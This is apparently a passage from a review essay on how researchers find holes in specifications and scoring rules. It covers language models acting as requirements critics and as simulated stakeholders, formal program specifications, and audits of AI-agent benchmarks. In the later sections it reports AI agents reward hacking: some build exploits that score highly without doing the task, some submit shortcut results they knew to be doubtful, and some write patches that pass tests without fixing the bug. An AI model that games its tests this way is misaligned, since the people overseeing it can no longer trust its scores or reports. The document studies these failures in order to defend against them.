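*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) applies obstacle analysis to systems that learn from data. Its example is a car that brakes when a neural network detects a pedestrian. Software generates scenes that vary the weather and the pedestrian's attributes, such as size, clothing and direction, and runs them in a driving simulator. The car failed to brake properly for some children, for some people crossing from left to right, and in some bad weather. The researchers group such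 failures, identify the condition they share, and then change the training data, the braking system, the requirement or the stated limits on where the car may drive.

This closely resembles the sampling and grouping steps proposed for a simulated critic, except that a stated requirement determines what counts as a failure. Bennaceur and colleagues say they don't claim to find every failure in the real world, because the software combines only the attributes that someone has listed. For example, their simplified experiments left out animals, so a dog could never run into the road, although their published software can include pets.

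### Language models as analysts

Requirements engineers traditionally learn goals and facts by interviewing people and writing down what they need. Several recent trials gave part of this job to a language model. These trials are useful evidence about finding missing requirements, but the evidence is much weaker when people liked the model's suggestions than when the suggestions matched things that went wrong in practice.

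Hymel and Johnson (2025), in *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering*, recruited 50 people who each had an idea for a piece of software. GPT-4 wrote a list of requirements from each written description in response to a single prompt, and a freelance expert wrote another in an hour. Each person then rated both lists for their own idea without knowing who or what had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4's lists scored 1.12 points higher on average for how well they matched the idea, a statistically significant difference.

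Hymel and Johnson also report a trend for GPT-4's requirements to be more complete, by 10.2%. Participants could rate a list "not complete", "fairly complete" or "fully complete", and 10.2% is how much more often they chose "fairly complete" for GPT-4's lists. With about 50 participants, that is a difference of five people. The overall difference in completeness was far from statistically significant (p = 0.877), so the trial gives no good reason to think that GPT-4 left out less than the experts did.

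Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret. The trial measured whether people liked the lists, and it had no independent record of what each list should have contained. Someone who has never thought about what a banking app should do when a customer dies will not notice that a list of requirements leaves it out. The comparison also put the experts at a disadvantage, because asking questions is a large part of their job and they couldn't ask any. The problem with the ratings would remain if the trial used a newer model than GPT-4, although a newer model would surely write better lists.

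Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, ran a trial at eSentire, a cybersecurity company. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcripts of 12 interviews, each about an hour long, in which employees described how they work. The model first listed the requirements that people had stated outright. At its best setting, it found all of them, and 73% of the items on its list were correct. Most of the errors came from treating a mention of manual work as a request to automate it. This step measured recall only for requirements that somebody had said aloud.

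The model then inferred 104 latent requirements, which nobody had stated but which seemed to follow from the interviews and a description of the company's software. Two of the company's experts rated whether each would save time over doing the task by hand. One thought that 73% would and the other 77%, which gives the reported average of 75%. They often disagreed about which ones. On a simplified rating scale, their Cohen's kappa was 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

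Both experts said that the suggestions were often new to them, which is encouraging for using a language model as a critic. But nobody knows how many latent requirements there were, so the trial can't measure recall. The 75% is closer to precision, judged against two people's expectations instead of the truth. In about half of their comments, the experts complained that the suggestions lacked technical detail, and in about a sixth, that the suggestions relied on capabilities the company's tools don't have.

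The suggestions were also ways to save work, rather than rules whose absence could hurt someone. One was to transcribe and analyse every recorded call automatically, which may well reduce the time team leaders spend listening to their analysts' calls. The analysts might strongly object to having software assess everything they say, but the rating scale didn't measure that. Sivakumar and colleagues write that future versions should consider whether a requirement is ethical, lawful and acceptable to the people concerned, which a simulated critic could help to judge.

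### Language models as users

Other researchers had models play the users. An early example was Elicitron, from 2024. As *iReDev* (Jin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes it, Elicitron creates a varied set of simulated users, has them imagine using a product, and then interviews them to bring out needs that nobody had stated. *iReDev* reports that it identified such needs effectively and did better than a traditional method of interviewing people. Many later systems lack a comparison with a human method, but this one compared Elicitron with needs collected through interviews, not with failures of a finished product.

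In the iReDev system, six agents, including a simulated end user, write a requirements document together. Its developers tested it on ten software projects, using automatic measures and a language model as judge. This shows even less about missing requirements, because the judge may overlook the same things as the agents.

The trial most relevant to a critic's accuracy is *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well a model interviews a user. The researchers removed details from full descriptions of 101 websites to create 632 hidden requirements. A language model, called the oracle user, is given the hidden requirements for one website and reveals them only when the interviewer asks a relevant question. For example, someone who wants a site for looking up shares might have a preference about what the reports contain but never mention it unless asked.

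Jin and colleagues tested seven models as interviewers, and the best found only 32% of the hidden requirements. This figure measures recall against details that the researchers had removed, not against real failures. The models found almost none of the requirements about visual style, which made up roughly a third of the total, so the best model must have found nearly half of the others. Preferences about colours and layout matter little for safety, but a critic that missed half of the important gaps would still be disappointing. Asking the models to reason step by step made their questions more efficient but did not reliably increase the number of requirements they found.

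Jin and colleagues also checked the oracle user against people. They took 33 recorded interviews about software for a salon and a ski company, replayed the interviewer's 555 questions and remarks, and let the oracle user answer in place of the person. They compared when the oracle user and the person revealed a hidden requirement, and found an agreement of 0.73 by Cohen's kappa. In 8% of the relevant cases, the oracle user revealed something the person had kept back, and in 13% it failed to reveal something the person had mentioned.

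The oracle user's task was much easier than a critic's, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that a model can stand in for a user. The researchers gave the oracle user the hidden requirements and told it whether each question was relevant to one of them. It only had to answer the relevant questions and politely decline the rest. The people in the interviews may not have been ordinary users either, since the interviews come from earlier work that the paper elsewhere groups with studies using role-played stakeholders or students.

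A simulated critic has no list of hidden requirements. If it plays a parent in the hillside district, it has to work out that the parent might need water at three in the morning. The *ReqElicitGym* check shows that a model can behave like a person who knows what they want, but not that it can work out what that person would want. To test that, researchers could give a model only a short description of each person, have it predict their needs, and compare its predictions with what those people said in their interviews.

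### Simulated stakeholders and the risks of AI

Two recent projects come even closer to a simulated critic, because they ask models playing different stakeholders what could go wrong. *Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) examines three imagined uses of AI: a medical assistant that decides who needs surgery, a self-driving car, and a system that blocks suspicious payments. GPT-4o listed stakeholders for each use, such as surgeons, patients and nurses for the medical assistant. A tool based on language models then judged which risks from an existing catalogue applied to each stakeholder.

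The researchers define a conflict as a risk that applies to at least one stakeholder but not to another. The stakeholders were in conflict over 20 of 30 risks for the payment system, 14 of 25 for the car and 10 of 47 for the medical assistant. Yadav and colleagues conclude that a stakeholder's role strongly affects how they see risk. The researchers didn't ask any real surgeons or patients, so the trial didn't measure recall or whether anyone found the output useful. The trial also couldn't have revealed a new kind of risk, because all the risks came from a catalogue.

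The conflicts might reflect the tool's errors rather than differences between the simulated stakeholders. To make the results stable, the researchers reworded each description in six ways and kept a risk only if it appeared for every rewording that produced any risks. Suppose a risk applies equally to all nine stakeholders, and the tool misses it 1% of the time. Across the 54 rewordings, the chance of at least one miss is about 42% if the misses are independent, and a single miss is enough to create a conflict.

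*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) compared risks of companion chatbots suggested by simulated stakeholders with risks that people had thought of. A language model starts with a few obvious stakeholders, such as developers and users, and asks each who else the chatbot affects. This extends the list to include parents, pharmacists and mental health researchers. Software connects these stakeholders in a network, and each suggests risks after seeing what its neighbours suggested.

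For the comparison, 45 people who work with AI had produced 244 risks in eight workshops of less than two hours each. Only 108 of these, or 44%, matched a risk from any of the automated systems tested. This is the closest the trial comes to measuring recall, and it pools all the systems, so no single one can have done better. The workshops' list is not a record of real failures, and some of the unmatched risks may have been far-fetched.

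Five experts rated the risks for novelty and other qualities. The most novel risks came from stakeholders who link otherwise separate parts of the network. For instance, the simulated parent suggested that a child might rely on the chatbot so much that it harmed their social development, while the product manager worried about compatibility with existing infrastructure. Ranking risks by how well their stakeholders link separate groups gave an average novelty score about 1.1 points higher, on a five-point scale, than asking a single model.

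These ratings are limited evidence that a system can find missing requirements. The researchers used only the risks that matched one from the workshops, so a system got no credit for finding a risk that nobody there had thought of, which is exactly the kind a critic should find. The parent's worry about relying on technology received the highest possible rating for novelty, but Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier research had already documented it. The ratings measure how unusual a risk seemed to experts, not whether specification writers would have missed it.

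The researchers then tested whether simulated risks help people think of others. They divided 40 young chatbot users, most of them from non-Western backgrounds, into 11 teams. Five teams started from risks that the workshops had produced, and six started from the same number of simulated risks. Each team listed direct consequences of companion chatbots, then the consequences of those, then a third layer of consequences.

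| Average number of risks per team | Started from workshop risks | Started from simulated risks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second layer | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third layer | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| All layers | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The teams that started from simulated risks found about a third more risks, and all of the increase was in indirect consequences. They listed an average of 3.5 risks about failures of the AI system itself, while the other teams listed none. This supports the middle view, in which simulated objections start a discussion among people. However, the trial had only 11 teams, and none started from a plain list by a single model, so the network of stakeholders may not have caused the increase. The trial also didn't check how many of the risks were real, so the longer lists may not be better.

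Zhou and colleagues warn that their simulated stakeholders could be "algorithmic caricatures", especially of marginalised communities, because models learn from text that misrepresents people in those communities. They add that their choices of prompts and networks may have introduced further biases. Teams should therefore use the tool only to prepare for work with real people, and never give its output to auditors or regulators as a substitute for what those people say.

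A caricature can still prompt a useful discussion, and the teams in the experiment were free to ignore anything that seemed silly. It does more harm when researchers use it to decide whom to talk to next. Zhou and colleagues suggest that if a simulated mental health advocate turns out to be important, organisers can use this to justify recruiting a real one. That is sensible, but a group that the model leaves out would be neither simulated nor invited. An organiser could guard against this by also asking attendees who is missing.

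## Tests on code specifications and automatic scoring rules

Researchers can often use a computer to check whether a suspected flaw in a code specification or automatic scoring rule is real, whereas they can only check a simulated parent's worry about a chatbot by asking more people. They can construct a wrong output and see whether the specification accepts it, or write a program that skips an AI agent's assigned task and see whether it still gets full marks. These tests therefore give the most direct evidence on whether language models find real flaws, but they don't cover the other half of a critic's job, which is predicting how people would react.

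### Soundness and completeness

Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts correct outputs and complete if it rejects wrong ones. Researchers can score both with a set of tests, each pairing an input with a correct output. They get wrong outputs by altering the correct ones. Then

soundness = correct outputs accepted ÷ all correct outputs tested

completeness = wrong outputs rejected ÷ all wrong outputs tested

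Engineers can score a specification before anyone writes code. In these terms, a gap in a safety specification makes it incomplete, and a cautious rule that also blocks useful gene therapies makes it unsound.

The sorting specification that requires only increasing order illustrates how the scores work. The example uses five wrong outputs for the input 2, 1, 2, whose correct output is 1, 2, 2. Each row of the table adds a condition to the ones above it.

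| Condition | 2, 1, 2 | Empty list | 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | 20% |
| Every output item is in the input | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | 40% |
| Every input item is in the output | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | 60% |
| Each item appears equally often in both | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | 100% |

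All four versions accept 1, 2, 2, so they all have a soundness of 100% on this test, even though the first version is nearly useless. The versions in the first two rows also accept the empty list. The version in the third row rejects it but still allows a program to drop or duplicate items. Only the last condition requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input.

An author can also write a specification that is too strict. For a sorting function, the rule "each item is larger than the one before" rejects the correct output 1, 2, 2. A test with the input 3, 1, 2 wouldn't reveal the mistake because that input has no repeated numbers.

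The completeness score depends heavily on which wrong outputs the researchers choose. If all five had been out of order, the first version would have scored 100%. Lahiri writes that the altered outputs should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make. Writing them is much like producing candidate outcomes for a critic to judge.

### Specifications that models write

Language models learned to write specifications in the right form before they could reliably give them the right meaning. In Planetarium, an older benchmark, models translate a planning problem, such as how to stack some blocks, into a formal language. Planning software could solve 94.4% of the problems GPT-4o wrote, but only 24.8% of all its translations matched the original text. The 24.8% figure is the lower end of the range that Dantas and colleagues give for such translations. GPT-4o is long out of date, and the tests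 of newer models mostly use short programs.

In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models released up to late 2025 on 164 programming problems. In one problem, the program must sort every third item in a list and leave the rest where they are. A correct specification requires that the output is a rearrangement of the input, that the other items haven't moved, and that every third item is in order. Without the first condition, a program could comply by putting a zero in every third place.

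The researchers checked each specification against an average of 756 correct outputs and ten wrong ones. A specification passed if a model could prove that it accepted every correct output and no model could prove that it accepted a wrong one. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 28.05% of its specifications passing, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, with 1.22%.

Even good specifications score low on this test, so these figures are less bad than they look. When Yang and colleagues ran the test on specifications that experts had written and reviewed, the best model could prove for only 30.49% of them that they accepted all the correct outputs. A failed proof can mean a bad specification or a weak prover, so 28% is not an estimate of how many specifications were right.

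*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 specifications that a verifier had accepted for Java programs. Of these, 22.7% placed no condition on the program's result, and in 5.6% of cases the code itself had changed. Only 35.6% both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs. Several of the models were old, but the verifier would still accept an empty specification from a better model.

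One example is a program that swaps capital and small letters and leaves other characters alone. The model's specification required only that a small letter become some capital letter, so a program that turned every "a" into "Q" would comply. The specification also ruled out inputs such as "+", which the program handles correctly. The verifier didn't flag that the condition on outputs was too loose or that the condition on inputs was too strict.

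Misu and colleagues' software scores the conditions on inputs and on results separately, and identifies whether each is too weak or too strict. Three coding agents wrote adequate specifications for more tasks when they received these scores as they worked, as judged by tests they had never seen. So models can repair a flaw in a specification better when an external tool has located it.

Lahiri describes an experiment in which models wrote conditions for large Java projects with hundreds of real, recorded bugs. The conditions caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool had missed. That recall is low, and the models are from the GPT-4 era, but few other tests compare a model's output with real failures.

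### Specifications misled by faulty code

Most of these experiments assume that the program is correct. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead used 903 faulty C programs that people had submitted to programming contests. They gave a model each program and its contest requirement, and asked for a specification without saying that the program was wrong. If the specification follows the requirement, verification should fail, because the program doesn't do what the requirement asks.

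The researchers sorted the specifications by running them on the contests' test cases. They called a specification "misled" if it passed verification because it described what the faulty program does, and "weak" if it passed because it was too incomplete to expose the fault.

| Model | Faithful to the requirement | Misled by the code | Too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 235 (26.0%) | 27 | 6 |
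| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 (24.6%) | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 219 (24.3%) | 36 | 33 |

Only about a quarter of the faulty programs got a faithful specification. The true figure for GPT-5.5 could be much higher, because 303 of its specifications were too complicated to classify automatically. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the results probably understate what these models can do.

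Of the 185 specifications that wrongly passed, 60% were misled, meaning they had copied the program's mistake. The rest were weak, meaning they left out a condition. A reader might notice a missing condition more easily than a misled specification, which states the wrong behaviour as if someone had asked for it.

Automatic feedback can make this worse. When Wang and colleagues let the models revise their work using the verifier's messages, GPT-5.5's successful specifications rose from 110 to 166 on 500 correct programs but fell from 256 to 251 on the faulty programs. A failed proof is a good reason to change the specification only if the program is correct.

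A simulated critic could make the same mistake. If its prompt explains that the controller closes a valve at night to protect the tanks, the critic may treat dry taps as part of the plan. A prompt that describes the outcome but omits the controller's design and its reasons would be safer, much as the better method in *claimcheck* withheld the requirement from the model that translated the contract.

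### Auditing the tests for AI agents

A benchmark for AI agents usually gives the agent a task, such as fixing a bug, and then runs a script to score the result. The script is in effect a specification of success, and like any specification it can have loopholes. These matter more when developers also use the script as the reward in reinforcement learning, because the model practises whatever earns a high score and so learns to exploit the loopholes.

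*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an auditing tool built around a coding agent. The tool works out how a benchmark computes its scores and looks for eight kinds of flaw known from past incidents. It then builds an exploit meant to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks, and runs it through the official scoring. BenchJack reported 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits reached near-perfect scores on nine of them. Most often, the flaws arose because the agent being tested shared a workspace with the scoring script, or because the script relied on information the agent could alter.

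The scores clearly show that the exploits work, but some of the 219 flaws are harmless unless they occur together with others. BenchJack also searches from a list of known kinds of flaw, which helps it find more flaws of those kinds but may not help it find new kinds.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) later measured BenchJack's recall. The project started with more than 31,000 public runs by AI agents on three benchmarks, and people checked 456 of them for cheating to build a record of exploits that agents had actually used. BenchJack found between 23% and 94% of the complete exploits, depending on the benchmark. BenchShield, which traces how an agent's actions could influence its score, found 77% to 100% from the task files alone and cost up to 65% less per task. BenchJack's wide range suggests that a single recall figure for a critic can be misleading.

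Scoring scripts can also reject correct work. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models compare each task's instructions with its reference solution, scoring script and software setup. In a benchmark of 102 scientific tasks, the models found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators later confirmed. In one, the instructions told the agent to analyse one data file, but the reference solution read another. In another, the instructions asked for chemical formulas in a standard notation, but the script checked for drug names. The creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed these tasks several times. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who know their own solution well stop noticing what the instructions leave out. The same would apply to people who write safety rules.

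They also ran the method on 50 biology tasks that experts had re-examined independently. The experts' revisions covered 24 separate issues, and five models together found exactly the same problem in 20 of them (83.3%). This is a good measure of recall against human reviewers, but precision is unknown because a model's extra objections might be false alarms or problems that the experts overlooked. The audit cost less than $15.

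### What counts as a confirmed hole

Running a suspected exploit can prove that it passes the tests, but it might still be a legitimate solution. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 for patches that would pass the tests for 49 real software bugs without fixing them. The model produced passing patches on 14 tasks, but on three of these, every passing patch was the correct fix. On the other 11 tasks, 22.4% of the total, at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix when Rajan ran both. Counted by task, the attack's precision was 79%. The attack on the original sample of 50 tasks cost $1.43.

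The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found such patches for 57.8% of the tasks on average. A claim that a set of tests has few holes therefore depends as much on the attacker as on the tests. Each of three runs found holes in 28 or 29 tasks, and together they found holes in 35, so each run missed some holes by chance, and repeating the search could find them.

The prompt for these attacks included part of the reference fix, which made them easier. Without that part, Sonnet 5.5's rate dropped to 32.0%, and 31% of its passing "exploits" were the reference fix, perhaps because the easiest way to pass a small task's tests is to do the task properly.

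Attacks also miss flaws in scoring scripts that a simpler method finds. On 40 scientific tasks, Rajan took correct outputs, corrupted them in known ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows, and ran them through the scoring scripts. Five scripts accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks to a file with the important numbers missing. An AI agent with an hour per task to find exploits had scored zero on the four of these five tasks that it finished. An attacker looks for shortcuts, and a loose tolerance lets wrong answers through without offering much of a shortcut.

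### Exploiting and fixing in turn

Several teams alternate between a model that looks for exploits and one that repairs the rules. This is close to the repair loop proposed for safety specifications, except that a machine confirms each loophole instead of a person.

BenchJack's developers first tried a single round of repairs, which stopped the original exploits almost everywhere. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired benchmarks again, only four of the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Where the agent ran in the same process as the scoring script, each patch blocked one way to exploit the benchmark and left others open. On the four better-designed benchmarks, up to three rounds cut the share of exploitable tasks from near 100% to below 10%, and to zero on two of them.

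Zero here means only that BenchJack could no longer build a working exploit, and its measured recall on other benchmarks suggests it may have missed some exploits. The single-round result is perhaps more useful to engineers. If repairs to a safety specification keep failing, the fault may lie in how the system is built, in which case more rules won't help.

Rajan describes two similar projects. One ran a hacker, a fixer and a solver on 1,968 tasks and found that an agent could cheat on 323 of them (16%). The solver is needed because a fixer can make any task safe by making it impossible to complete. The other project lowered Claude Opus 5's rate of successful attacks on one benchmark from 69.9% to 12.1%.

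The repair step often failed in Rajan's own experiment. A model wrote new tests to block the known exploits, and 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result also failed on the reference fix. These tests were unsound because they would have rejected correct work. A second model judged whether each new test blocked its exploit. When it said yes and running the test could settle the question, it was right only 51% of the time. Before Rajan added any automatic check, this judge reported that seven of eight exploitable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

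Results improved a lot with such checks. Rajan later produced a working test, one that accepts the reference fix and rejects the wrong one, for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a public training dataset. Engineers who repair a safety specification can do the same by keeping a collection of acceptable trajectories and one of rejected trajectories, and running every proposed rule on both.

Maintainers still do much of the work. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes a workflow for a benchmark of command-line tasks in which agents collect evidence and propose repairs, and maintainers review them. Rajan reports that maintainers of another coding benchmark spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. In a single round of attacks, Sonnet 5.5 then found holes in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version.

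In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) made an auditor part of training. They trained one model to exploit a learned reward and another, the auditor, to detect the exploits, then reduced the reward whenever the auditor flagged a likely exploit. For one small model, the rate of cheating on programming tasks fell from 56.9% to 18.4%, and its honest performance improved slightly. But because the auditor's judgments affect the reward, the trained model can learn to produce whatever the auditor accepts. Dalrymple's scheme does not use feedback this way.

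### Which loophole a system finds first

A long list of holes raises the question of which to fix first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this for models that learn mathematics by trial and error, with a second model as the judge of their answers. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense, such as a stray bracket in place of a solution. A model can learn to give a nonsense answer only if it happens to produce one and the judge happens to accept it. The researchers therefore multiplied the two rates:

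exposure = how often the model produces the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

Suppose the judge accepts pattern A 90% of the time and pattern B 50% of the time, but the model produces A in 1% of its answers and B in 4%. With 256 answers per training step, A earns about 2.3 undeserved rewards per step and B about 5.1. B therefore has the higher exposure, though someone who tested only the judge would worry more about A.

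In 12 of the 36 main training runs, the model exploited a pattern, and each time the first one it exploited was the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted that first pattern in six of the 12. The models cheated only on hard problems, where a nonsense answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward.

In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern by rule, as an engineer might after an audit. The model then found a different pattern, and in three of the four runs exposure had predicted which one. These results support, on a small scale, the sceptics' point that fixing one flaw leads a system to exploit another. They also suggest that it would be sensible to recalculate the exposures after each repair.

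The models were small, and the researchers had to teach them the nonsense patterns first. Without this training, the starting model produced them in 19 of 174,760 answers. The method also forecasts only the first exploit, and in several runs a different pattern later replaced it.

For a controller found by searching a formal world model, engineers would do better to rank loopholes by the harm they permit than by exposure. A rare loophole may never matter for a model that learns by trial and error, because the model has to encounter it many times before exploiting it becomes a habit, whereas a thorough search needs to find it only once.

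### Recognising a violation and avoiding it

A model that cheats might not realise it, in which case it would make a poor critic, or it might realise and cheat anyway. *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, August 2026) provides evidence on this. It tested seven AI agents on three kinds of data-analysis task, each with a tempting shortcut. In one kind, records from the same source appeared in both the training data and the test data, so an agent could look up an answer instead of predicting it. The shortcut raised the public score but was useless on a hidden set of data. An agent could ignore it and, in two of the three kinds of task, still make honest predictions.

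Two models that could see the hidden scores judged each run. On average, they classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 76.1% for runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.8% for runs by Kimi K2.5, which often recorded no experiments. Newer models have since replaced most of these agents.

Warning agents against this kind of shortcut in the prompt lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the fall, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it had no visible effect.

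Prasad and colleagues then had another model read the runs that both judges had called reward hacking. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of what they were doing in at least 88% of those runs, and the seventh, Kimi K2.5, did so in about half.

An agent counted as aware, though, if it either described the shortcut or questioned whether it was valid, which are quite different behaviors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned the shortcut's validity in 34.7% of its reward-hacking runs and submitted the result anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 1.1%, and in 77.9% it presented the shortcut as a successful strategy. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a similar pattern in 13 older models, which gave an explicit rationale in 72% of the episodes where they exploited a task, often presenting the exploit as ordinary problem-solving.

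This helps the case for simulated critics because it separates following the spirit of a rule from recognizing when someone else violates it. A model that can't be trusted to do the first may still be able to do the second, since a critic has no score to raise. The evidence is partial, because the awareness figures come only from runs in which cheating had occurred and so give no false-alarm rate. An agent that calls a shortcut a success has noticed the loophole but doesn't see it as a problem, so a critic would have to be asked directly whether the people who set the task would object.

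Looking for holes is also practical because closing a hole looks far more reliable than asking a system not to use it. Thaman found that simple changes to the test environment, such as hiding files the agent didn't need, cut the rate of exploits by 87.7%, from roughly 6.5% to below 1%, without reducing success on the tasks. The warning in *BaitBench* cut the rate by about a tenth, though the two benchmarks are too different for a strict comparison.

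### Holes that no machine can confirm

All these tests depend on something that already defines success, such as a list of correct outputs, a reference fix or a hidden dataset. Even then, the tests show only that two results differ, and someone still has to decide whether the difference matters.

In an audit of a coding model's training data, Rajan ran 873 patches that had been included because they passed their tests. Of these, 169 gave a different answer from the reference on a case that the task description mentions. A model reviewed the 169 and judged 60 to be wrong, 91 to be harmless and 18 to be unclear. A second model, which didn't see those verdicts, agreed that 56 of the 60 were wrong and judged another 32 to be wrong. No person labelled any of them. In 15 of the cases judged harmless, the patch followed the task description more closely than the reference did, so the reference was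 at fault.

*BenchShield* reports the same limit after comparing six standard ways of isolating an agent from the scoring script. Running the script in a separate environment blocks most of the ways an agent can interfere with its score, but none of the six methods helps if the scoring rule doesn't capture the purpose of the task. For example, an agent can download the answers and submit them in the right format without crossing any technical boundary, and only someone who understands the task can tell that it cheated.

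Outside software, there is often no easy way to check whether a program has succeeded. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI agents that write programs for robots and laboratories. On one benchmark of robots handling objects, the best of 13 models that judge success from images had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. In another project, about a quarter of the failed attempts involved a condition for success that the robot's instructions had left out or contradicted.

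Most of the holes a simulated critic is meant to find are of this kind, so high recall on coding benchmarks, where success is clearly defined, may not carry over to them.

Engineers can still use the completeness score. For the water network, they could list outcomes that the town has already rejected, using accident reports and years of complaints, and calculate the share that the specification forbids. They would add an outcome to the list whenever residents confirmed one of the critic's predicted objections. The score would show whether a later change to the rules again allowed an outcome they had previously forbidden, but not whether the list was missing an outcome that nobody had complained about yet.

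## Tests on written rules for AI models and network standards

A model spec is a developer's written rules for how its AI models should behave. Because the rules are in ordinary English, a computer can't check an answer against them as it can check a program's output against a code specification. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for flaws in specs by giving many models the same awkward requests and measuring how much their answers differed. They argue that if models trained on the same rules behave very differently, the rules are probably contradictory or unclear.

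### Requests that set two values against each other

The study started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs, and for each pair a model wrote a request that makes it hard to respect both values. It also wrote variants in which the user already leans towards one of them. More than 410,000 scenarios remained after the researchers removed refusals and incomplete results. In one, a user who is presenting to the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs.

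Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Newer models have since replaced them. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and then matched each real answer to one of the descriptions. It did this for both values, and the researchers defined disagreement as the larger of the two standard deviations:

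D = max(SD of scores for value 1, SD of scores for value 2)

Suppose five models advise an internet company on whether to charge poor rural areas less. They score 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1 for social equity, and 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3 for business effectiveness. The standard deviations are 1.96 and 0.4, and D is the larger of the two, 1.96. Averaging the two deviations would give 1.18 and partly hide the split over equity. Zhang and colleagues counted a D of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. D can only be that high if at least two models' scores for the same value are three or more points apart.

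### What disagreement predicted

The researchers then tested the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's model spec. Three judging models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole spec, a request and an answer, and labeled the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. In the table, an answer fails unless most of the judges found it compliant. Each column covers 1,000 scenarios.

| | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
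|---|---|---|---|
| All five OpenAI models passed | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one failed | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five failed | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The share of scenarios in which all five models failed rose from 0.7% to 9.7% across bands of increasing disagreement. Zhang and colleagues focus on these scenarios because if models try very different answers and all of them break a rule, there may be no answer that complies.

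The table is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. At least one model failed in 239 of the 1,000 random scenarios, and all five failed in 11 of those 239 (4.6%). Among the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed most, at least one model failed in 821, and all five failed in 51 of those (6.2%). A difference that small could easily be chance. So disagreement strongly predicts that at least one model will break the rules, but once one has, it hardly changes the odds that the other four have too. Hard requests could produce this pattern even if the rules were fine. However, a wide range of answers should make it rarer for all five models to fail, so even an unchanged share is slight evidence of a problem with the rules.

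The judges also disagreed with each other. On average, two judges gave the same verdict 72% of the time. They flagged about 40% of answers as a problem, and judges who did that at random would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two judges, measures how far they got from chance towards perfect agreement:

κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

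The judges agreed only moderately, which affects the main result. In the band with the most disagreement, all five models failed in 9.7% of scenarios when a majority of judges had to object, but in 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough.

### A contradiction and an ambiguity

One contradiction arises between the principle "assume best intentions" and the spec's safety restrictions when a user asks for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate uses in research. Helping may break the safety rules, while refusing means assuming the worst about the user. The conflict seems to arise because the spec's list of forbidden content doesn't mention the particular risk, so a model can't tell which should take priority.

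The request about internet prices exposed an ambiguity in the spec. One answer emphasized fairness to poor areas, and another emphasized the needs of the business. Both were reasonable, but both broke the principles "assume an objective point of view" and "don't have an agenda". The spec doesn't explain what would make an answer to a moral question objective, and there may be no objective answer.

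A third example is closest to the kind of gap in a specification that a simulated critic is meant to find. A user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested safer ways to stay protected and others offered nothing, but the judges passed every answer. A bare refusal satisfied the rules, much as an empty list satisfies a sorting specification that only requires the output to be in order.

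### From disagreement to a hole

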